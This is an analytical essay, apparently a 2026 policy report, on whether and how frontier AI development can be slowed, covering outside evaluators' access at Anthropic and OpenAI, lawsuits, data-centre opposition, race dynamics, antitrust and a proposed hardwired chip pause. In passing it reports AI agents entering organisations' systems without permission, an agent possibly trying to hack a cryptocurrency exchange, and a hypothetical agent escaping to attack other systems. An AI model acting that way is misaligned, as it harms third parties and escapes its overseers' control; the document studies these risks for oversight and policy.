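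The public part of the evidence comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and it falls to 1.4 if the calculation includes every developer's models. An unusually slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later speedup look bigger than it is. The benchmarks alone are weak evidence that the pace doubled, and METR relied partly on evidence that isn't public.

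METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Overall progress can speed up by much less, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

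METR also criticised what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress.

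METR had been harsher about the previous risk report. In a review published in May, it found that Anthropic had concluded too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was very low. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence that had emerged since the model's release, and it expected Anthropic to correct the public report. METR's objections can evidently improve a lab's account of its risks, but none of these reviews is known to have stopped a model.

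### Who can check the evaluators?

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and identify which ones depended on redacted evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other labs "a roadmap" for going faster.

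McCandlish has a point, because publishing methods for faster progress would work against slowing the field down. But the same redactions protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell how many of them serve safety. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued against this kind of arrangement in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) warns that the science of losing control of AI is too young to rely on an expert's private judgment. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and other researchers need to see the evidence to develop them.

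One way around the problem would be to show the full report to officials who can keep it secret. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would give the evidence to lawmakers but not to rival labs.

Anthropic also dropped one part of the study halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer. Dropping this part is arguably more worrying than the redactions, because nobody outside Anthropic got an answer, whereas an evaluator has at least seen the evidence behind a redacted finding.

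### How embedded evaluators work

McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September. Those began work in October, and the White House Accord also commits the labs to outside audits. The terms vary a good deal:

| Lab and evaluator | Access | What the evaluator may publish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Six people with company laptops, office space and access like that of the lab's own risk teams | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
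| Anthropic and SecureBio | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Six people for four months, studying whether models secretly work against their developers | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | Not reported in detail |
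| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks, studying the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |

The Anthropic terms come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, and the OpenAI terms come from Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's fourth evaluator, Goodfire, studies the inner workings of models and mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers.

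METR's position at Anthropic has improved quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, discloses that it was covered by older terms, which let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions to that review. METR can now publicly question a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models remain off limits.

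OpenAI's arrangements are weaker than Anthropic's. Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access, but the November agreements are short pilots on narrow topics. METR proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour but got only one training run to study. Zvi observes that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which matters most for deciding whether a halt is due. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

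The people who know where to look may also be afraid to talk. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with METR on its Hugging Face report, apparently for sharing information improperly during an outside safety project. All three say the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. They have reasons to be angry with OpenAI, but they know its systems well, and the published terms support much of what they say.

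An embedded evaluator who objects to a training run can tell the lab's managers, publish within the agreed limits, or leave. The evaluator can also brief lawmakers, as METR president Chris Painter did in written testimony to the Senate in September. The lab can continue the run despite these objections, whereas the supervisor that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose could halt it.

### Do evaluators depend on the labs?

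METR mostly doesn't need the labs' money, though critics say that evaluators can't be independent because they need the labs' money and goodwill. It is funded by donations, takes no payment from AI companies and refuses gifts from employees of frontier labs. In August it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so it could afford to lose any single donor. It does accept a large amount of free model use from the labs, which would be expensive to replace.

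Other evaluators have closer commercial ties. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, which could hope to sell other services to AI companies. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Zvi cites, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a rule that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. This rule is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't address the hope of future contracts or jobs. Even on METR's team, one member discussed a role at Anthropic during this period, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

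The complaint that evaluators depend on the labs' goodwill is much stronger. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators and can decline to invite them back, and METR admits that criticising redactions could affect its future access. But Anthropic gave METR more access in August and October, after METR called its evidence inadequate in May. This doesn't prove that other labs would do the same, or that Anthropic would if an evaluator threatened a major release.

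Financial auditing has a similar problem, because companies pay the firms that check their accounts. Payment can corrupt an auditor, as Arthur Andersen's work for Enron showed. But American law requires a listed company to file audited accounts, so it can't avoid awkward questions by going without an auditor. AI auditing is moving slowly in the same direction. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes auditor access as becoming a legal obligation and cites an Illinois law, SB 315. AVERI, an auditing institute that the former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, supported the bill. A legal right of access would make evaluators less dependent on AI companies' goodwill, though they would still need a regulator to act on what they found.

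### Investigating without permission

Transluce has shown that outsiders can sometimes investigate AI systems without an invitation from the developer. In September, it reported that an agent, apparently OpenAI's, might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange. OpenAI had no control over the report.

Outside investigations are valuable because the lab can't narrow the question or delay the answer. But traces left on the open internet rarely prove who sent an agent, and only the lab has the records that could settle it. Outside investigators also can't find an agent that never leaves the lab, and they usually start after the agent has done something.

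Transluce's later agreement with OpenAI will give it access to unreleased models and the results of internal tests, but it can't tell the public what it learns about models that stay inside the company. In September it had less information but was free to publish all of it. It would probably be best to have evaluators both with and without such agreements, and to make sure that those who sign one can still publish what they find independently.

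### What letters, protests and polls have achieved

Campaigners began by asking the labs to stop. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling on labs to pause training any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. No lab paused, and Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched xAI the same year. In September 2025, protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and neither company agreed to their demands.

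These campaigns may still have had some effect. By September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk were all saying the industry should slow down, and more than a thousand lab employees had signed a letter of their own. It is hard to know how much credit campaigners deserve, because the models had also become more alarming and OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company.

The public mostly sides with the campaigners. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Pew Research Center found the same year that 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. But these views may not affect how people vote, and support for rules does not necessarily mean support for halting development.

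Ballot measures could turn public opinion into law without waiting for legislators, but the labs can afford to propose their own. When Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed a California measure on chatbot safety for children, OpenAI proposed a rival. The two merged their proposals in January 2026. The combined measure would not have halted the training of a frontier model.

### Blocking data centres

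Local opponents of data centres have stopped more than any other campaigners. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, counted $18 billion of American projects blocked and $46 billion delayed between May 2024 and March 2025. It then counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed in about three months. Heatmap, a climate and energy news site, found that developers cancelled at least 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Those 25 would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts of electricity.

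The totals may overstate how much building the opposition has prevented. A delayed project may open only a few months late, and developers often propose more sites than they expect to build. Some cancelled projects would have been dropped anyway because they couldn't get power or a tenant. But opposition is widespread. About seven in ten Americans told Gallup in 2026 that they would oppose an AI data centre in their area.

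Opponents of a data centre have power because it needs land, water, electricity and usually a vote by local officials. Residents can attend the meeting where officials vote, and can later vote those officials out. They can do this without understanding how a model works or having access to a lab.

Blocking one site doesn't necessarily reduce total compute. In August 2025, the city council in Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected a large complex called Project Blue. The developer then pursued the same site, outside the city limits, with a design that used less water. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, required the city to get their approval before giving developers large tax subsidies. The vote didn't stop a campus for OpenAI that was already under construction there.

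To reduce the total, opponents would have to block sites faster than developers could replace them, or win a ban over a much larger area. In April 2026, Maine's legislature passed a temporary ban on large new data centres, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. Even a ban across the United States would leave existing chips running and might send new ones abroad. OpenAI's Stargate programme alone was meant to reach 10 gigawatts, about twice the combined capacity of the projects on Heatmap's list.

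Local opposition might still slow the field a little. Sites with enough electricity are scarce, so a developer that loses a good one may have to accept a worse site or wait longer for a connection. The slowdown would affect models a year or more away, whether or not they had adequate safeguards. Most opponents are worried about electricity bills, water and noise rather than dangerous AI, and a developer can address many of those complaints with money. Microsoft tried this in January 2026, when it promised to pay enough for power to protect residents from higher bills.

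### Who can take a lab to court?

A federal court in the United States can't stop a training run just because a campaigner shows that it is reckless. The person suing must have standing, which means a concrete injury, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. To get an injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, they must also show that future harm is likely. A past injury alone is normally enough only for compensation.

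These rules are a serious obstacle to a lawsuit over catastrophic risk. A plaintiff might argue that an unreleased model could help kill millions of people, but a judge would probably call that injury speculative. An injunction might be too late if the court waited until the injury was no longer speculative.

The organisations that OpenAI's agents entered without permission would have a better case because the intrusions have already happened. To get an injunction, though, they would have to show that it was likely to happen to them again. OpenAI would answer that it had fixed the flaw. A court might then order better containment rather than a halt, since judges usually try to fit the order to the injury.

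Data centres are easier to challenge for the same reason. A neighbour can point to a particular building and say how it will affect the value of their house. A judge can also rule on a data centre without deciding whether anyone should build more AI. In August 2025, a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a plan for one of the world's largest groups of data centres, after residents complained that the county hadn't given proper public notice.

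A lawsuit can also change a company's behaviour before any judgment. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. A year later the company said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, and in January 2026 it agreed to settle. Other families had sued by then and regulators were asking questions, so Garcia's case was only part of the pressure. Although the change came slowly and only after a death, the case is still a fairly clear example of a private person helping to stop a use of AI.

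Courts can move faster when the harm is immediate and easy to prove. Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the Pentagon in March 2026, about two and a half weeks after it sued over its designation as a supply-chain risk. But Anthropic had expensive lawyers, a government order to challenge and obvious losses. A campaigner who wanted to stop secret training runs would have none of these, and might not know when a run was under way.

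### What Musk and the attorneys general won from OpenAI

Elon Musk had a better claim to sue OpenAI than most critics because he had co-founded it and given it tens of millions of dollars. He sued in federal court in August 2024, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block the company's restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI finished restructuring that October, months before the trial. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding.

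The case therefore didn't change OpenAI's structure or training, or settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises. Musk also owned a competing lab, so restraining OpenAI would have helped a rival. The trial did produce useful evidence, including Zico Kolter's testimony about his safety committee.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California got much more without a trial. They supervise charities on the public's behalf, so they didn't need to show that OpenAI had injured them. OpenAI had planned to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and campaigners, including former employees, urged the two officials to stop the plan. In May 2025, after discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. The final agreement in October added the safety committee's power to halt a release.

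This is probably the most important concession civil society has helped win from a frontier lab. The campaigners supplied legal arguments and public pressure, and the attorneys general had the authority. Timing also helped, because OpenAI needed the officials not to object and risked losing part of SoftBank's investment if it missed its deadline. It would be hard to repeat at Anthropic, which was never a charity and has already listed its shares.

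State attorneys general also have an advantage in ordinary cases. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of SB 53's safety rules, so a campaigner who finds a breach has to persuade that office to act.

### Does civil society only supply information?

Residents and local officials have blocked data centres, and a judge cancelled the Digital Gateway rezoning in response to a lawsuit by residents. But with frontier models, evaluators, campaigners and litigants can do little more than inform other people, since none of these groups has yet obtained an order halting a model.

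Defenders of civil society reply that information and pressure have come before most of the stops that others carried out. Perez's incident study can't settle this, because Perez didn't score who had prompted each stop. The best-known cases of 2026 give the idea only limited support:

| Stop | Where the decisive information came from |
| --- | --- |
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Amazon |
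| OpenAI's halt, July | Hugging Face and OpenAI's own records |
| OpenAI's halt, September | OpenAI's monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | OpenAI's researchers |
| Anthropic's training delay, November | No single source; METR had published its assessment 25 days earlier |

Companies supplied the decisive evidence in the first four cases. METR's findings may have influenced the Anthropic delay, but Anthropic already knew most of what METR had learned.

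The effects of outside pressure are harder to trace than those of evidence. OpenAI might have handled its July halt differently if journalists and lawmakers hadn't been watching, and Anthropic might not have invited METR in if nobody outside had demanded scrutiny. Evaluators also look for problems before there is a victim or a customer with a complaint, which Amazon and Hugging Face can't be expected to do. That work would have a more predictable effect if an evaluator's serious objection automatically went to an official who could order a halt, with a deadline for a reply.

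## If one lab or country stops, do the others carry on?

A lab that stops alone may lose its place at the frontier without making the world much safer. In the July 2026 staff letter, which Zvi reproduces in full, the signatories wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. Someone can therefore sincerely want the whole field to stop and still work at full speed.

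### Why two labs might both continue

A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Two equally strong labs, A and B, each decide whether to stop. If they make the same choice, they split the market, which is worth 50 to each. If only one continues, it gets 80 and the other gets 10. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The risk of one is zero if both stop, 30% if one continues and 40% if both do. Multiplying each prize by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe gives what each lab can expect:

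| | B stops | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **A stops** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 7, B gets 56 |
| **A continues** | A gets 56, B gets 7 | A gets 30, B gets 30 |

A does better by continuing, whatever B does. It gets 56 instead of 50 if B stops, and 30 instead of 7 if B continues. The same is true for B, so both continue and get 30 each, although each would get 50 if both stopped.

A conditional pledge can change this. Suppose A promises to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues. B can no longer get 56 by continuing while A stops. It gets 50 if both stop and 30 if both continue, so it should stop. But B has to believe the promise, and A would still gain 6 by breaking it in secret. With more than two labs, a single refusal frees all the others from the pledge. Tech Trenches used the phrase "a pledge that never has to be kept" to make this complaint about a slowdown that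 Anthropic offered in June 2026 on condition that every rival joined.

Inspectors would make such a promise easier to believe. Suppose each lab restarts as soon as an inspector catches the other cheating, which returns both to 30. A lab that cheats then gets 56 if it goes undetected and 30 if it is caught. Once the chance of detection exceeds 23% (6 ÷ 26), it would do better on average to keep its promise and get 50. But even certain detection won't deter a lab if inspectors find its secret project so late that it still ends up with more than 50.

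A large enough penalty for continuing also works. If one lab has stopped, a fine worth more than 6 makes stopping the better choice for its rival. But two labs that are already racing would carry on unless the fine exceeded 23, the difference between 30 and 7. The fine must also apply to both labs, which is hard to arrange if one is in California and the other in China.

### What the example takes for granted

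In this example, a lab gains by continuing alone because the winner has a 70% chance of enjoying its prize. If both labs put the risk of racing alone above 37.5%, they would expect less than 50 from it, and each would prefer to stop as long as the other did. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI goes really badly wouldn't be high enough to make them stop with these payoffs, since a lab racing alone at that risk could still expect 60.

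The example also counts a catastrophe as only the loss of a business. An executive who expects to die in it might score it at −100 instead of zero. Continuing alone is then worth only 26, so both labs would willingly join a stop. But if B continues, A still does slightly better by continuing (−10) than by stopping (−23), because stopping lowers the risk only from 40% to 30%. Fear of AI therefore gives a lab a much stronger reason to join a stop than to stop alone, unless the lab is so far ahead that its own work causes most of the danger.

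*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a more realistic model. Two profit-maximising firms can change their speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. A disaster becomes possible once the better of the two firms' AI models gets ahead of safety research, and it would end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. At intermediate levels, racing and pacing themselves are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. When the risk is high, racing is no longer stable.

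Patience and faster safety research both make pacing easier to sustain in this model. Secrecy makes it harder, because a firm that can hide its newest AI system can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. When the firms are pacing, the one behind keeps racing until it catches up, while the leader may wait. So a real-world competitor that carries on for a few months after the leader slows down hasn't necessarily refused to cooperate.

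### What rival labs did in 2026

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September 2026. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind soon backed it. Executives at Microsoft also called for some sort of pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). This was remarkable agreement among fierce competitors, especially given Musk's legal disputes with rivals. But the endorsements committed them to little. The most concrete promise was OpenAI's to admit embedded evaluators, and none of the reported statements gave a date for stopping anything.

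Google released four versions of Gemini 4 between mid-October and 18 November, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, an aggregation site that is not a strong source. Critics contrasted these releases with Anthropic's training delay, but the comparison is a little unfair. Google must have trained most of these models before the delay began in November, and Anthropic released two models of its own that month. A better test will be whether Google starts its next large training run on schedule.

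OpenAI responded to Amodei's November essay with its own proposals. Within hours, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more measurable limit based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Models with lower perplexity tend to be more capable. Developers would commit not to go below an agreed score until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to pass a specific milestone.

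A shared number is attractive because a rival can check it, but Pachocki acknowledges that these scores are hard to compare between labs and miss any progress made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that a lab could game the score by, for example, training a very capable model that never used the letter Z, since that model would presumably predict ordinary text badly. They still think the limit would do some good alongside other rules.

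### How much of a lead is there to lose?

The pressure to continue depends partly on how quickly a rival would catch up. Estimates vary with what they compare:

| Comparison | Estimated gap |
| --- | --- |
| Leading American labs with one another | Rarely more than a few months |
| Best open-weight models behind the best closed ones | About four months |
| Chinese models behind American ones, by release date | About seven months on average |
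| The same, counting models American labs keep internal | About nine months |
| Chinese models if they couldn't learn from American ones | 13 to 14 months |

The last three rows come from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which draws on work by Epoch AI and the Institute for Progress. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so the four-month and seven-month figures aren't fully consistent. They probably reflect different tests and periods.

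ChinaTalk argues that an American slowdown would shrink the American lead less than people expect, because Chinese labs make much of their progress by following American ones. They distill American models, copy methods that American labs have already shown to work, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. If American labs released their models six months later, Chinese labs would have six months' less material to learn from.

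The other part of the argument is about compute. The top American labs have about 16 times as much as the Chinese labs, and the Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months. On those figures, American labs could give up half their compute and lose only about three months of their lead.

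These estimates are uncertain, particularly for distillation. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by 90 to 99%. If the reduction lasts, Chinese labs would lose less from a slowdown, though the American lead should also be longer to begin with.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds the same idea into a formal model. In the model, a country six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, because it has less left to copy as it gets closer. But Gan took the 12 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rate of copying to match, so the model illustrates the argument but adds no independent evidence for it.

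### How long does Anthropic's delay postpone the danger?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project estimates Anthropic's six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, even though six weeks sounds like a meaningful fraction of these leads. The estimate works out to about one day for every two or three weeks of delay.

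The estimate comes from a computer model of AI progress in which better AI models speed up the research that leads to their successors. The forecasters used it to estimate how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive if the pretraining run started six weeks late and everything else continued. The delay is small largely because Anthropic's staff can keep testing ideas with the models they already have, and can use what they learn when the large run begins. Two to three days is the middle of a range of possible outcomes, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

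According to UA.News, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research has continued but says it will make up for only part of the lost time. Both views could be right, because the next Claude could arrive several weeks late while the wider process of automating AI research barely slows. The delay may also be useful in ways the estimate doesn't measure, because Anthropic is moving staff to safety work in the meantime.

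Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect in the same forecasts, because the wait recurs with every model. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of rapid automation, would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

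In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's latest model to estimate that the shorter wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They explain that researchers would carry on with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Their results agree with Lifland's, which suggests the arithmetic is right, but both calculations would be wrong if the AI Futures Project has misjudged how much AI speeds up research.

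### Would a joint pause break antitrust law?

An agreement between competitors to produce less is a classic violation of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American law against cartels. A company can be fined up to $100 million, its executives can go to prison for up to ten years, and injured customers can claim three times their losses. A safety motive may not excuse such an agreement. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, despite the society's argument that price competition would lead to dangerous structures.

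Suspicion of regulatory capture would make a joint pause harder to defend. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to use regulation to prevent competition. A private agreement between the two biggest labs to delay new models would look much like what Luria fears, even if both had good reasons for it.

Altman said in September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. He is right about steps a lab takes alone, but a public offer to pause if others do carries more antitrust risk. In 2006 the FTC accused Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, of using a call with analysts to invite its only rival to end a price war. It is unclear whether regulators would treat a safety pledge the same way.

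The government could remove the antitrust obstacle fairly easily. A law ordering every lab to pause would make a private agreement unnecessary, and antitrust law lets companies lobby together for such a law. The Defense Production Act allows the president to sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Antitrust law is therefore a serious problem mainly for labs that try to coordinate against the government's wishes. Alberto recounts that Trump responded to the September appeals by saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

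### What the United States and China have agreed

During a Chinese state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House moved to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation, according to a footnote in Amodei's November essay. A hotline could help if an AI agent escaped in one country and began attacking systems in the other, but it wouldn't limit training or let either side inspect the other's labs.

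The Times of Israel reports that Amodei would build on this in stages. He thinks the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as helping to make biological weapons. Joint standards for testing models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. Starting with the easiest agreements is sensible diplomacy, but they do the least to slow a race.

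Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rivals have accepted much more intrusive terms before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites. But inspectors can count missiles, whereas a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers.

### Rules for one country's labs

A government could solve the race between its own labs by applying the same rule to all of them. Lifland and colleagues set out four possibilities:

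| Rule | How it might work |
| --- | --- |
| Temporary pause | Labs must spend all their compute on serving customers |
| Compute shares | At least 70% goes to customers and 25% to safety research that labs publish |
| Older models for research | Labs may use a model for AI research only about nine months after its training ends |
| Risk limit | Independent assessors keep each lab below a set risk, such as 1% a month |

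The first rule is the simplest and is meant as a stopgap. The compute shares would leave only 5% for everything else, including making models more capable. Labs would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the 25% for safety research, so they would have little reason to use it to develop a commercial advantage. Auditors therefore wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research.

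They think a well-run risk limit would be the best option in principle, because it would reward a lab for choosing safer methods. But nobody can yet measure existential risk to within 1%, and a limit of 1% a month would allow a risk of about 11% a year, which is frighteningly high.

The choice of rule also matters if another country keeps racing. In Gan's model, a monthly risk limit or a delay on using new models for research lowers the risk from the leading country's own AI but raises the risk for the world. Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when models are most dangerous, which can let a less careful follower catch up. Compute shares spread the delay more evenly. This suggests that a domestic rule shouldn't be judged only by its domestic effects, though the result depends on Gan's assumption that the follower learns less from each month of safety research.

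### An agreement with inspectors

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate with China. If China refused, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Amodei rejects a pause. They disagree partly about time, since Lifland thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead over China.

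The AI Futures Project prefers an agreement called Plan A, which would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). As Gan describes it, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Each country declares its compute, inspectors count the chips, and labs train only in audited data centres. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a similar coalition, led by the two countries, that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but keep today's safe applications.

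Verification is the hard part. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country might cheat by running forbidden experiments on a small secret cluster and then using the results in permitted training at a monitored site. Software that checks what chips are doing can't help with chips that inspectors don't know about. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* favours the simpler method of having American and Chinese inspectors work inside the labs and read the staff's messages and work logs. This would be much harder to fool than software alone, but it would expose trade secrets to a foreign government, which both countries would hate.

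Any such agreement gets harder to sustain the longer it lasts. If chip production continues during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up faster each year, leaving the other less time to respond. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. Deterring it therefore takes more and more monitoring, which after about 19 months costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, while doubling it prevents a deal altogether. These numbers are illustrative, but even 32 months is far short of Plan A's five years.

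### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a way round this problem. Their "hardwired pause" would end the production of chips that can train frontier models, so the compute available to anyone who cheated would stop growing. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the proposal. The article also appeared in English in Mint.

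The plan is conceivable because so few companies can make advanced chips:

| Stage | Main suppliers |
| --- | --- |
| Mirrors for lithography machines | Zeiss (Germany) |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the circuits | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), almost alone |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
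| Advanced packaging, which joins the chip to its memory | TSMC |

Shipping one lithography machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so smuggling one would be difficult. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that the small number of facilities makes it feasible to monitor chip production, or to halt it in the worst case, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today. China comes closest to having its own supply chain. William Fithian, a statistician who co-wrote the proposal, told Nautilus that China can build the second-best type of lithography machine but still needs other components from abroad.

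Factories would switch to inference-only chips. Inference means running a finished model to answer a question. Training also requires the chip to calculate and apply a change to every weight in the model. An inference-only chip would restrict the operations needed for those extra steps, so that even a very large number of these chips would be impractical for training. Some designs would build an approved model's weights permanently into the circuit. Such chips already exist but sell poorly because new models soon make them obsolete, a disadvantage that a pause would remove.

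Until inference-only chips replaced the existing training chips, governments would have to register the training chips and check that nobody was using them for training. Fithian admits that the tools for this are still in development, but thinks the scale of frontier training gives inspectors a big advantage. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. Anyone cheating would have to divert that many chips while pretending to use them for customers.

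A secret data centre would also need a lot of electricity. Each advanced chip draws about as much power as an average American home, according to If Anyone Builds It's *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a supplement to a book that argues for a worldwide halt. Satellites can spot the buildings and power lines. Someone could hide the chips inside a mountain and run them on diesel generators, but 200,000 chips would need about 20 tanker trucks of fuel a day.

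The authors think a pause of this kind could last a decade or more.

### Objections to a hardwired pause

The estimate of a decade depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency doubled every year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 3,100 after five years and about 100 after ten, which inspectors would have little hope of finding. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that cheating could become easier, but reply that good monitoring limits the temptation and that a country that breaks the agreement risks larger losses later when the race resumes. A pause would probably slow efficiency gains too, since researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* also proposes making it illegal to publish some AI research. That might work, because few people have the necessary skills, but it would severely restrict science.

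Existing chips may be a bigger weakness in the early years. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips already sold. Eichengreen and colleagues agree that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of chips. Fithian expects paper trails to help, because a business that hides $10 million of computers from the tax authorities loses a large deduction. This is convincing for an ordinary American company, but much less so for a government that bought the chips itself and wants to conceal them.

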